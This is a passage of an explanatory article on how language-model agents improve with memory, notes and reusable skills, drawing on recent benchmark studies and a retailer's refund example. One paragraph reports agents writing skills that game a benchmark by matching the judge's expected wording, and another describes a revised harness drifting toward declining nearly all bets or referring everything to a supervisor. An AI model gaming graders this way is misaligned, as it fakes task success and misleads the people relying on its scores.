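Suppose the retailer's agent retrieves ten past bundled returns. In four it issued a separate refund for each order, with an average value of 0.8, and in the other six it paid a lump sum, with an average value of 0.3. The overall average is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.3 for separate refunds and −0.2 for a lump sum. If the model would otherwise choose separate refunds 30% of the time and a lump sum 70%, then with $\beta = 2$ the probability of separate refunds rises to about 54%.

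The formula comes from a trade-off between choosing actions that worked well and staying close to the model's original behaviour. Write $\pi$ for the model's original probabilities and $\pi'$ for the new ones. The method looks for the $\pi'$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,\hat A(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The second sum grows as the new probabilities move away from the old. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, makes $\pi'(a)$ proportional to $\pi(a)\,e^{\beta \hat A(s,a)}$. Taking logarithms gives the addition above. This is therefore the best adjustment for a given set of estimates, but the estimates can still be wrong if the evaluator rewards the wrong steps.

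An action the agent has never tried has no past values to average, so the method sometimes gives it a value slightly above the average. This bonus shrinks as the agent gathers experience of similar situations. It leads the agent to try new actions now and then, which is harmless in a text game, but the retailer would not want its agent to experiment with customers' money.

On WebArena, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 35.6% of the time without memory and 47.0% with this method, averaged over five attempts at each task. It reached 51.4% on the fifth attempt. The full set of runs cost about \$290, compared with \$200 without memory.

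Li and colleagues also tested the agent when it could use memories only from other tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.4% to 55.0% on a discussion site and from 23.4% to 37.0% on a shopping site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on a site for managing code. This is better evidence of learning across tasks than the bank experiment. Tasks on the same website share its menus, so what the agent learns about navigating the site in one task can help with the next. In one example, the model gave a higher probability to looking for customer reviews under "Catalog", but the agent had learned from experience that they were under "Marketing". Counting only those two options, the adjustment raised the probability of the right link from 45% to 73%.

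Most of the improvement came from the retrieved experience, not from adjusting the probabilities. When Li and colleagues put the same experience into the prompt instead, the success rate on the discussion site was 54.6%, compared with 57.6% with adjusted probabilities and 39.6% without memory. On the site for shop administrators, this produced about 70% of the full gain.

For many companies, written notes may therefore be the better choice. A supervisor can correct a sentence about refunds more easily than an average of stored values. A written rule can also introduce an action that the model would never generate on its own, which the method cannot do. And some providers do not reveal the model's logits, so the method has to rely on a numerical confidence rating that the model writes for each action.

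### Deciding which notes to trust

A note that seemed sensible when the agent wrote it may turn out to be useless. Microsoft's *EvoLib* therefore gives each note a weight and updates it as the agent works. For each task, the agent drafts several solutions with different notes in its context, then scores them itself. The credit a note earns is

$$\log(\text{average score with the note}) - \log(\text{average score without it}).$$

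If solutions drafted with a note score 0.8 on average and the others score 0.5, the note's credit is 0.47. If the averages are swapped, its credit is -0.47. The weight of a written lesson is its average credit over all the tasks on which the agent has used it, so one misjudged solution usually changes the weight only a little. EvoLib first selects the notes similar to the task, then draws from them at random, favouring those with higher weights.

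EvoLib also stores reusable procedures. Each procedure's weight includes credit for the solution it first came from. When a new note closely resembles an old one, a language model tries to merge them into a more general note. On BigCodeBench, performance fell when Xu and colleagues turned off merging or gave all notes equal weight.

EvoLib solved 72.8% of the planning puzzles, each of which came only once, compared with 65.0% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. It stayed ahead whether the puzzles came in order of difficulty or at random, with its largest lead, nine points, in random order. Random order is closer to what a retailer faces, because customers don't arrive in order of difficulty. On a second set of tasks, simulated science experiments, EvoLib led the next best memory by less than a point.

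It's easy to compare several drafts of a program or a proof, but the retailer can't refund the same customer in three different ways to see which works. It could try the variants in a simulated copy of its order system, or wait for enough similar returns to compare those handled with and without a note.

The bank agent instead revised its notes by using the outcome of each task to rate the notes it had retrieved. A note that had supported a failed approach got a bad rating, even if it sounded authoritative. But the instructions forbade the agent to contradict or weaken a verified rule, or to rate one as wrong for being too strict. This protects good rules from a confused agent, but it would also have protected the retailer's 60-day rule after the return window changed.

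### Where the loop breaks

A note can be too specific to use again, like one customer's order number, or too general to change what the agent does, like a reminder to "check refunds carefully." Fang and colleagues describe how a lesson can be too specific even without names or numbers. The agent may not retrieve a note about finding the artist that Spotify recommends most often when the user wants to move a phone alarm, even though both tasks involve logging in and reading through a long list. To fix this, they divide each task into parts, write notes on each part, and remove names and other details from the descriptions. In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues instead choose among rules by description length, which favors short rules that explain many failures.

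A lucky success can also produce a bad note. Suppose the agent refunds two orders in a lump sum, and the payment goes through because the customer used the same card for both. The agent notes that a lump sum works, then gets the next refund wrong because that customer used two cards. A single success is weak evidence that the agent could repeat it. In the bank experiment, Mistral Large without memory solved 13 tasks at least once in four attempts, but eight of them only once.

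The agent can also credit the wrong step for a success. Many of the bank's conversations ended with a farewell or a transfer to a colleague, which usually wasn't what had solved the problem. Tablan and colleagues therefore gave the agent a list of the actions that had changed something and told it to pick the decisive one. The retailer could wait for a second success before it treats a note as a rule. If a bad method works by luck 30% of the time, it will work twice in a row only 9% of the time.

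A correct note is also useless if the agent never finds it. Let $b$ be the agent's success rate without the note, $h$ its success rate after reading it, and $r$ the probability that it retrieves the note when needed. Its overall success rate on those tasks is then

$$b + r\,(h - b).$$

If the note would raise success on bundled returns from 30% to 90% but the agent finds it only half the time, success rises only to 60%. A mediocre note that the agent always finds could produce the same result. To tell the two cases apart, the retailer's engineers can rerun the failed returns in a test environment with the note placed directly in the agent's context. They should improve the search or the note's description if the agent now succeeds, and rewrite the note if it still fails.

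## How an agent builds reusable skills

The retailer's note on bundled returns contains only the rule that the agent must call the refund tool once for each order. An agent that reads it still has to work out which items came from which order, how much to refund for each, and whether the money arrived. A skill stores the whole procedure, with a name, conditions for when to use it, steps written in words or code, and a check on the result.

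Many agents now keep each skill in a folder built around a text file named SKILL.md. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts, and the table illustrates them using bundled returns.

| Part | What it might hold | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Bundled return: use when a customer sends back items from more than one order" | Before it chooses a skill |
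| Procedure | Group the items by order, work out each refund, call the refund tool once per order | After it chooses this skill |
| Extra files | Return windows by purchase date; a script that groups the items | Only if the procedure sends it there |
| Check | Each refund has reached the customer's card | Before it closes the task |

For language-model agents, the idea of building reusable skills goes back to Voyager (2023), an agent that explored Minecraft, chose its own goals, and saved the programs it wrote in a library for later use.

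### From repeated work to a working skill

A procedure is worth storing only if it recurs, so building skills starts with finding what the agent does repeatedly. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SpeedRunner, a system that does this with code. A language model attempts ten tasks with its current skills. A coding agent then examines the saved records and adds, edits or deletes skills before the next ten tasks.

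The coding agent writes small programs to search the records, so it doesn't have to fit them all into its context. In Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, it noticed that a function for walking to a resource often returned "not found". It counted between 116 and 250 calls to that function in each of the later batches and concluded that the resource was usually out of sight. It then wrote a function that searches the surrounding area before giving up.

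The agent then extracts the procedure, which requires records of successful runs. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a skill from five past runs of a task, and varied how many of the five had succeeded. They used two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, on three sets of tasks. The table gives success rates.

| Agent and task set | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from one success, four failures | Skill from five failures |
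|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 46.2% |

In all six comparisons, agents did worse with a skill written only from failed runs than with no skill. When one of the five runs was a success, the skill helped every time, though in one comparison by less than a point. The model writing the skill also has to be told which runs succeeded. With three successes and two failures on Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini CLI's success rate was 74.6% when the runs were labeled and 40.0% when they weren't. The gains may be smaller on new work, because Jiang and colleagues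 seem to have tested each skill on the same task its runs came from.

An agent extracting a skill must also decide what to leave out. Jiang and colleagues gave some agents a cleaned-up record of earlier runs instead of a skill extracted from them. Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with records and 59.1% with neither. The 6-point difference between skills and records has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.4 points. The 2.8-point difference between skills and no memory could be due to chance, although the average for skills includes those made from failures. Agents with records ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for agents with skills, probably because the records still contained unnecessary steps from the earlier runs.

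A new skill then needs a test. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), an earlier system that stores skills as code, originally retried the same task with the new skill and kept the skill only if the retry succeeded. This catches broken code but not a method that succeeded by luck, like the lump-sum refund. The retailer should therefore test the skill in a simulated copy of its order system, using new cases that vary as real orders do, such as an order paid for with two cards, a partial return or an order from before 1 April.

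When an agent files a skill, it should write a description that it can tell apart from the others, because the description affects $\mu$, the retrieval probability in the *Memento-Skills* formula. Jiang and colleagues placed the right skill among others and searched for it by embedding. When the other skills were similar, the search ranked the right one first 70.5% of the time in a library of five and 53.4% in a library of 100. When they were dissimilar, the figures were 96.6% and 93.2%. Two overlapping skills for returns could therefore cause more confusion than dozens of skills for unrelated work.

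A large skill library did surprisingly little harm when agents could choose which skills to open. As the library grew from five skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were the intended match fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. Some related skills probably helped even though they were not the intended match.

Repair starts when a skill fails in use. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to find an animal, but its search function picked out a "painting of a bee". The model maintaining the library added a rule to skip artwork. A person could fix a written skill the same way by adding a sentence.

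### Words or code

An agent that uses a written procedure has to read it and reason through it every time. A function does the same steps without further calls to the model. For bundled returns it might look like this:

```python
def refund_bundled_return(items):
    for order in group_by_order(items):
        refund(order.number, order.amount_due)
        if paid_to_card(order.number) != order.amount_due:
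            ask_supervisor(order.number)
```

The last two lines are the check. They would have caught the refund tool's switch to store credit in May.

Code saves the most when the same steps recur. In BabyAI, a grid world where an agent carries out short instructions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded about 67% of the time without skills. With SpeedRunner's functions, it succeeded almost every time and produced about an eighth as much output. Part of the improvement came from a function that handles instructions that list the actions in reverse order, such as "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball". The coding agent found this pattern by trying candidate functions on past instructions.

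A function can only handle the situations that its author foresaw. Huang and colleagues compared SpeedRunner with Online Prompt Optimization (OPO), which keeps its lessons as prose in the agent's instructions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, OPO ended with higher success on all three of their benchmarks, although SpeedRunner used fewer tokens. In Crafter, SpeedRunner's functions had cut calls to Gemini by 94% over training, which left the agent few chances to notice a zombie and change its plan. Huang and colleagues suggest that a capable model loses something when code makes too many of its decisions.

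The retailer can combine the two, using written instructions to decide whether a damaged coat qualifies for a refund and code to do the arithmetic that follows. People who write skills often do this. In a benchmark described below, a third of the human-written skills included scripts, whereas models wrote almost all of theirs as plain instructions.

### Libraries that grow and libraries that change

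Voyager only adds to its library. In Crafter, it accumulated about 1,080 functions on average, compared with 22 for SpeedRunner. One of its libraries had 212 nearly identical functions for collecting a single log of wood. When a new danger appeared, Voyager wrote another function for that encounter, while SpeedRunner gave its existing functions an option to fight back, which every function that called them could then use.

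Voyager's functions were too narrow to help the agent. Their number doesn't seem to explain its poor results, although too many functions can crowd an agent's context. Huang and colleagues took one of Voyager's libraries, with 909 functions, and showed the agent only the most recent 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800. The agent reached between 12% and 17% of the game's goals, no better than the 17% it reached with no library. These results don't establish how well Voyager works in Minecraft, because Huang and colleagues had to remove its ability to retry a failed skill from the same state.

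### A switch from electricity to classification

The same paper contains a rare test of what happens to a skill library when the work changes. The test uses ScienceWorld, a text game based on primary-school science. In one of the game's electricity tasks, the agent wires an unknown substance into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, then puts the substance in one of two boxes depending on whether the bulb lights. In the classification tasks, the agent searches several rooms for something of a given kind, such as an animal.

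Huang and colleagues had each method learn from 200 electricity tasks, then tested it on classification tasks with its library or instructions unchanged. The agent, again GPT-5.4-mini, found little use for what it had stored, and every method's success and cost moved back towards those of an agent that had learned nothing. The researchers then had the methods learn from the classification tasks and tested them on electricity again.

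| Method | What it keeps | Result on classification | Change in electricity success | Change in electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | Code that it revises | Highest success and least output; about 40 functions | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
| ASI | Code that it only adds to | Levelled off at lower success; about 160 functions | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| OPO | Prose that it rewrites | Lower success than SpeedRunner | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

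ASI kept everything it had learned about electricity, but the agent then had to work with a library four times as large. SpeedRunner risked damaging its old functions each time it edited the library, yet it lost little and became cheaper to run on the old task, probably because its functions were tidier.

The changes in success are too small to rank the methods by how well they remember. The usual test had 30 tasks, and Huang and colleagues ran each method three times. If they used the same test here, 3.3 points is three attempts out of 90, 4.4 points is four and 5.6 points is five. The changes in cost are much larger, so they are better evidence that revision is worthwhile. ASI may also have done worse because Huang and colleagues had removed its test of new skills, which needs a second attempt at the same task. On electricity tasks alone, restoring that test raised ASI's success, especially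 early on, but SpeedRunner still produced about 65% less output.

The experiment tests one switch, in one direction, between tasks that have little in common. A retailer that starts selling clothes faces a smaller change, because much of its procedure for returning a kettle also applies to a coat.

### Four ways to learn a skill

SpeedRunner practised on hundreds of tasks, but a company may want a usable skill from just one example. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of producing one. Its 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known vulnerabilities, each come in several versions. The researchers chose tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill but could complete with a human-written one. Six models wrote skills from one version of each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on all the versions.

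| Method | How the model produces the skill | Success rate | Share of skills the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | | 10.2% | |
| One-Shot | Writes it once | 30.4% | 71% |
| Self Feedback | Attempts the task, reviews its own run and revises | 31.1% | 67% |
| Teacher Feedback | After a failure, questions a teacher who can see the human-written skill | 27.5% | 60% |
| Skill Creator | Analyses the task, looks for edge cases, writes the skill and runs automated checks | 27.3% | 84% |
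| Human-written | | 74.5% | 88% |

All four methods roughly tripled the success rate, but the best pairing of method and model reached only 38.8%. The skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the original, so they were not specific to one example. A more common problem was that they left out part of the procedure. The Skill Creator results also show that an agent can use a skill and still fail if the skill omits something essential.

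Giving the model more examples did not help either. On three office tasks, One-Shot skills gave 56.7% success when the model saw one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model wrote a more general skill to cover all the examples and left out useful detail. The retailer could write its skill from one well-understood return and save the others for testing.

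The effect of repeated feedback depended on its source. Zhong and colleagues extended two of the methods to four rounds on the office tasks, with Sonnet 4.6 writing the skills. When the model reviewed its own work, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When the teacher gave the feedback, success kept rising through the fourth round.

But this result comes from three tasks and one model, and few supervisors have a finished skill to consult when they answer questions. Across all 20 tasks, where the teacher answered at most two rounds of questions, Teacher Feedback did slightly worse than Self Feedback. There is therefore a good case for outside correction in office procedures with definite steps, but its value for other work is uncertain.

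### What a skill adds to remembering

An agent that works through a long series of tasks could improve just by remembering the earlier ones. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate that effect from the effect of skills. They arranged 500 tasks into five streams of 100, covering law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Each stream runs roughly from easy to hard, and later tasks reuse abilities from earlier ones. In finance, for example, early tasks involve reading figures from a table, and later ones include finding a company's cost of capital.

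In the sequential runs, the agent saw a grader's feedback after each task and could then create or modify skills. In the independent runs, the reset baseline, it started every task with no history and no new skills. GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 were each tested on five streams. The sequential agent scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

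Guan and colleagues also tested the two stronger models on law, finance and healthcare with an agent that kept its earlier work and feedback in context but could not write skills. On tasks where every condition produced a valid answer, the average score was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with context alone and 0.582 with both context and skills. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping earlier work and feedback in context, at least over 100 tasks. A retailer's agent may handle thousands of returns, which no context window could hold, so it would still need a shorter record.

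Results differed by type of task, which the averages don't show. Skills did better than context alone in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, and tied in the sixth. Context alone did better in five of six comparisons on open-ended questions, where a model graded the answers against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills make the agent follow a fixed procedure, which helps with exact answers but hinders open-ended ones.

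Some of the improvement may have little to do with law or medicine. A skill that Opus 4.7 wrote for medical questions includes an instruction to write the output file before doing anything else, because the system sometimes cut the agent off. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a finance skill about matching the wording that the judge expects. Both skills help an agent do well in the benchmark, but a bank or hospital would gain little from them.

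GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote the most skills. It made 384, compared with 205 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but used them less often in later tasks. The number of stored skills is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

### When a skill makes things worse

Skills written by people can lower performance too. According to Dong and colleagues, the original SkillsBench study found that curated skills helped on average but reduced success on 16 of 84 tasks. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compared runs with and without skills in 947 cases and found worse results with the skill in 87 (9%). Some of those were crashes unrelated to the skill's content. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, agents misapplied or ignored the skill in 10% of cases.

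To find the causes, Dong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same tasks with different skills or none. They looked for pairs in which the run with one skill failed and a comparison run succeeded, then read the records to confirm that the skill had caused the failure. The table sorts the 125 confirmed failures.

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did a required part incorrectly | 46 | It gave net exports as a fraction of GDP instead of a percentage, so the figures were 100 times too small |
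| The agent left out a required part | 36 | The skill's example had no setting for the choice of model, so the agent's program had none |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 | It saved files in a different folder from the one the task specified |
| The software differed from the test's | 13 | The agent installed a newer package and checked its work with that |
| The procedure was too long to finish | 4 | |
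| The skill did not suit the task | 2 | The agent decided that required files were outside the skill's scope and didn't create them |

Nearly all of these skills were on the right subject, but the agent relied on them too heavily and treated an example or a default as a requirement of the task. At the retailer, a skill whose example shows a 60-day return window could lead the agent to apply 60 days to every customer. A skill's author can reduce this risk by labelling examples as examples and telling the agent that the task's instructions take priority over the skill.

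These figures describe failures that Dong and colleagues selected, so they don't measure how often skills fail. They also don't always show that the agent would have done better without a skill, because the successful run used for comparison had no skill in only 38 of the 125 cases. In the other 87, it used a different skill.

Skills can also waste tokens and time without causing a failure. Dong and colleagues found 182 pairs of runs in which both succeeded but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, including more than twice as much of at least one. The length of the skill's text explained 46 cases, and trouble with software packages explained 22. In the remaining 114, the skill made the agent do unnecessary work, most often repeating tests after the job was finished. A good skill includes a check, but the retailer might reasonably ask for one look at the payment record after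 a \$20 refund and a fuller review after a \$500 one.

Skills seem especially likely to hurt performance on easy tasks. In web development, *Signal or Noise?* (2026) reports that skills lowered success on easy tasks by 4.0 to 10.7 points, depending on the model, with no consistent loss on harder ones. The test allowed two attempts. An agent without a skill could fix a small mistake by choosing a different name or layout the second time, but a skill that prescribed those choices could make it repeat the mistake.

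A skill can also require more ability than the agent has. *Skill Transfer* (2026) gave weaker models skills that suited a stronger one. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%, probably because the skill left out steps that the stronger model takes without being told. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 15.5% to 25.5% with the same kind of skill, and to 48.5% after the paper's method added the missing steps. The stronger model also did better with the fuller skills. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model should therefore retest its skills and expect to spell out more steps.

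Even a skill that the agent never opens can hurt its performance. *The Regression Tax* (2026) traces some losses to skill descriptions alone, which the agent sees whenever it chooses among skills. Removing unused skills may therefore be better than keeping them just in case.

### Which work repays a skill

A skill has to earn back what it costs to make and the harm it does when the agent misuses it. Suppose it gains $g$ on each of $n$ suitable tasks and loses $l$ on each of $m$ tasks where it gets in the way. If making and testing it costs $K$, it pays when

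$$n\,g > K + m\,l.$$

Suppose the retailer receives 200 bundled returns a month and each failure costs \$6 of staff time. A skill that raises success from 30% to 80% saves \$600 a month. If it also causes five failures a month among ordinary returns, the net saving is \$570. A skill that costs \$1,500 to write and test would then pay for itself in less than three months. For 200 tracking requests a month, which the agent already gets right 95% of the time, even a perfect skill at the same cost would save only \$60 a month and take more than two years to pay for itself.

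A task is worth turning into a skill only if it comes up often and the agent fails at it for a reason that a procedure can fix. Jiang and colleagues found that with skills, problems with setting up software fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, while errors in the logic of a solution fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%. The best candidates are jobs with many fixed steps and a result that someone can check, such as bundled refunds, standard forms and monthly reports. Writing the skill as code is worth the extra effort if the steps hardly vary. An apology to an angry customer has no fixed steps, so the agent would probably do better with a few past examples in its context.

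The procedure also has to stay correct long enough for the savings to cover its cost. If the retailer plans to replace its refund tool in May, a skill finished in April has only a few weeks to recover its \$1,500 cost.

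## How to keep notes and skills correct as the work changes

When the retailer changes its return window or replaces its refund tool, the agent's old notes and skills stay in its memory store. By September, the 30-day limit covers every purchase from the past 60 days, so the agent's March note about approving returns up to day 60 is worse than no note.

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed and an agent that only added to its memory then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

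Other faults come from the way the agent keeps its notes. If it adds a 30-day note in May and leaves the 60-day note in place, the two rules conflict, and a customer's refund depends on which one the search finds. The agent can also drop a rule's conditions when it rewrites the rule. "For a return that spans several orders, issue one refund per order" might become "issue one refund per order", which is wrong when a customer has paid for a single order with two cards. The agent can also copy an old solution too closely. After fifty returns of clothing, it might ask a customer who is sending back a kettle for the size on the label.

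### What repeated rewriting does to good notes

Many memory systems have a model consolidate their notes (rewrite, merge or delete them) after every task or batch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidation does harm even when the experience behind the notes is good. Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, and had it write lessons from them. The model then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its context.

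When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of updates. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only a little over half by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model updated its lessons.

Part of the fall from 100% may come from how the puzzles were selected. They were chosen because GPT-5.4 had solved them earlier, but it does not solve such puzzles reliably, so its accuracy would probably have dropped on a second attempt anyway. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that it could solve, it averaged 58.5% over ten runs without memory. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two ways of updating, or the trend on the 33 puzzles, where average accuracy with notes fell from 55.1% after the first round to 38.5% after the tenth.

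Notes also lost their value on less artificial tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with lessons from 8 past tasks succeeded on 64% of new ones. With lessons from 128 tasks, it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no memory. One stored procedure encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of search results when it should have bought the product. The success rate rose when the researchers removed that procedure.

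Zhang and colleagues tested whether a stronger agent with full control over its notes would avoid such mistakes. Their coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own notes over 400 steps of ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

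All four models' scores rose at first and then fell, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory. Luck may explain part of each fall, since a model's best score out of many tends to be a lucky one. If the test had 50 puzzles, as elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5.5's 12-point drop is six puzzles. The 22-point drops are harder to attribute to luck.

### Which part of the update does the harm

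Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do each time it updated its notes.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the full records and write no notes | 76.6% |

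In these figures, showing the model its old notes did about as much harm as letting it rewrite them, which the paper calls the most damaging step. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 20.8 points when the model could still delete notes, and hiding the old notes raised it by 20 points when the model could only add new ones. Old notes probably do harm because the model interprets new experience in light of its earlier mistakes. When the model could see its old notes but not rewrite them, letting it delete some raised accuracy by 14 points.

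These sizes come from one model that updated its notes after every puzzle, so they will differ elsewhere. The retailer could still apply the lesson with little effort. The agent would write each new note using only the record of the task, and a separate step would delete duplicates and notes that had failed.

Full records did best in this test, and they often beat notes in other tests. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all its past records in context, and 58% to 85% with notes from earlier methods. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so the agent will often find a record of almost the same job. That may explain why records helped here, while records of similar puzzles made o4-mini much worse in Xu and colleagues' test.

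Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent will eventually need shorter lessons, but they recommend writing them selectively and keeping the records as evidence. In one of their experiments, an agent could keep a solved puzzle in full or turn it into a lesson, and it mostly kept the puzzles in full. When the researchers removed the full solutions and left the lessons, accuracy fell back to what it was without memory. An agent that could not write lessons did at least as well as one that could.

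### Forgetting with frozen weights

Freezing a model prevents the catastrophic forgetting that retraining can cause, but an agent built on that model can still lose abilities because its behaviour also depends on what it retrieves.

In the earlier example, a note raises success on bundled returns from 30% to 90%. In March the agent finds the note 90% of the time, so it succeeds at 84% of these returns. Over the summer it stores hundreds of notes about clothing, and its search now finds the right note only half the time, which lowers success to 60%. The agent then merges the note with several others and leaves out a condition, so reading it raises success from 30% to only 50%. The agent now succeeds at 40% of bundled returns, although its weights have not changed since March.

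Zhang and colleagues observed such forgetting in ScienceWorld, the science game from the skill experiments. An agent worked through 15 tasks one after another. In one version, the model wrote new notes from each task alone. In the other, it kept consolidating its notes into a single store that covered every task so far. The agent scored 203 points lower with the shared store, apparently in total over the sequence. Overgeneralised notes also built up about five times as fast in the shared store, and useless ones about twenty times as fast, as judged by a language model.

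Lessons from one task can interfere most easily with similar tasks. In ALFWorld, one type of task requires the agent to put an object somewhere, and another requires it to clean the object first. As the model distilled more lessons from one type, the agent did worse on the other, because the lessons no longer specified when they applied.

An agent can also overfit to a narrow run of similar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model ARC-AGI puzzles from a single family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A retailer's agent could develop the same problem during a sale in which nearly every return is a coat.

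Keeping separate notes for each kind of work reduces the damage. In ALFWorld, lessons the model wrote separately for each type of task worked better than lessons from a mixed pool, and the notes got worse faster when batches mixed types. The retailer could keep one file on refunds and another on deliveries, and review them separately. Forgetting is also easier to reverse in notes than in weights, as long as the company has kept the earlier version of the file.

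### Revising a harness while the work changes

Leaving notes alone would avoid the damage from rewriting them, but it would also leave the 60-day rule in place. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied what an agent gains from continual revision when its tasks change. Its system revises the whole harness, including instructions, skills, tools and memory.

They ran it on three task streams in roughly chronological order. The first had 5,075 bets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, from 6 to 22 February 2026. The second had 261 computer-security challenges from 2011 to 2024. The third had 503 forecasting questions, but some answers leaked to the models, so Liu and colleagues treat those results as exploratory.

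Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the tasks with frozen weights. After each batch of 100 bets or 20 challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 could revise the harness in four steps, with a separate context for each role:

1. An analyst reads the records of the batch and ranks the failures that keep recurring.
2. Researchers investigate possible causes in parallel.
3. Builders turn the findings into changes to the harness.
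4. Verifiers test the changed harness.

These roles share a workspace that the agent doing the tasks does not use. It contains the ranked list of failures, a log of the explanations the researchers have tested and the verdict on each, and a set of tests. When a rule stops working, a later reviser can look up why an earlier reviser added it. After batch 28 of the betting stream, for example, Opus added a rule for using a tool. It limited the rule so that an older rule about evidence kept priority, and it adjusted related instructions after batches 29 and 33.

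The agent got 80.9% of markets right with this system and 22.2% with the original harness, counting each market it declined to bet on as wrong. With the original harness, it bet on 31.5% of markets and was right on about 70% of those bets. With the revised one, it bet on 97.9% and was right on about 83%. About 47 of the 59 points gained came from betting more often and 12 from betting more accurately, by the method used earlier to split a fall in success. Always backing the favourite would have scored 72.0%.

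On the security challenges, success rose from 37.2% to 50.2%. This is probably the better measure of what revision adds, because the agent can't score on these challenges by following a crowd. The betting archive also contained labels that revealed outcomes, and Liu and colleagues could not establish whether the revising model had read any of them too early.

Revision can also make a harness worse. The paper compares eight ways of revising, some adapted from earlier systems. On the first two streams, the stored instructions grew in all 16 runs, but in four of those runs the agent did worse overall than with the original harness. A version of SkillOS, an earlier system that maintains a library of skills, was 19.6 points ahead in the second quarter of the betting stream but 20.7 points behind in the last. Between those quarters, its instructions doubled in length and the agent almost stopped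 betting. A retailer's agent that added a warning after every wrong refund could likewise end up referring nearly everything to a supervisor.

A single harness may also contain rules that suit one kind of task and hinder another. Liu and colleagues divide the agent's shortfall on a task into two parts:

$$V^* - V(C) = \big[V^* - V(C_x)\big] + \big[V(C_x) - V(C)\big].$$

Here $V(C)$ is the agent's expected success with its current harness $C$, and $V(C_x)$ is its expected success with the best harness that the same kind of revision could have produced for task $x$ alone. $V^*$ is the highest expected success that any harness of the permitted size could achieve with the available experience. The first bracket is the loss from how the system builds harnesses, and the second is the loss from using one harness for all tasks.

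Nobody can measure these quantities directly, but a test with several saved versions of a harness gives a rough idea of the second. On 40 security challenges, a general version solved 17.5%. When a model read each challenge's description and chose a specialised version for it, 35.0% were solved. Choosing the best version for each challenge in hindsight would have solved 55.0%, though that figure is partly due to luck because it counts a challenge as solved if any version succeeded. On the forecasting questions, the model's choices did slightly worse than the general version. Separate files for separate kinds of work can therefore help, but only if the agent opens the right one.

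### Frozen and updated harnesses on the same tasks

To test whether continued revision matters, Liu and colleagues copied harnesses at early and late points in the first two streams and stopped revising the copies. They ran each frozen copy on later batches and compared it with the harness they had kept revising. They also used energy distance to measure how much each later batch differed from the tasks just before the freeze.

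| Tasks | Method of revision | Frozen after batch | Comparisons | Frozen minus updated | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
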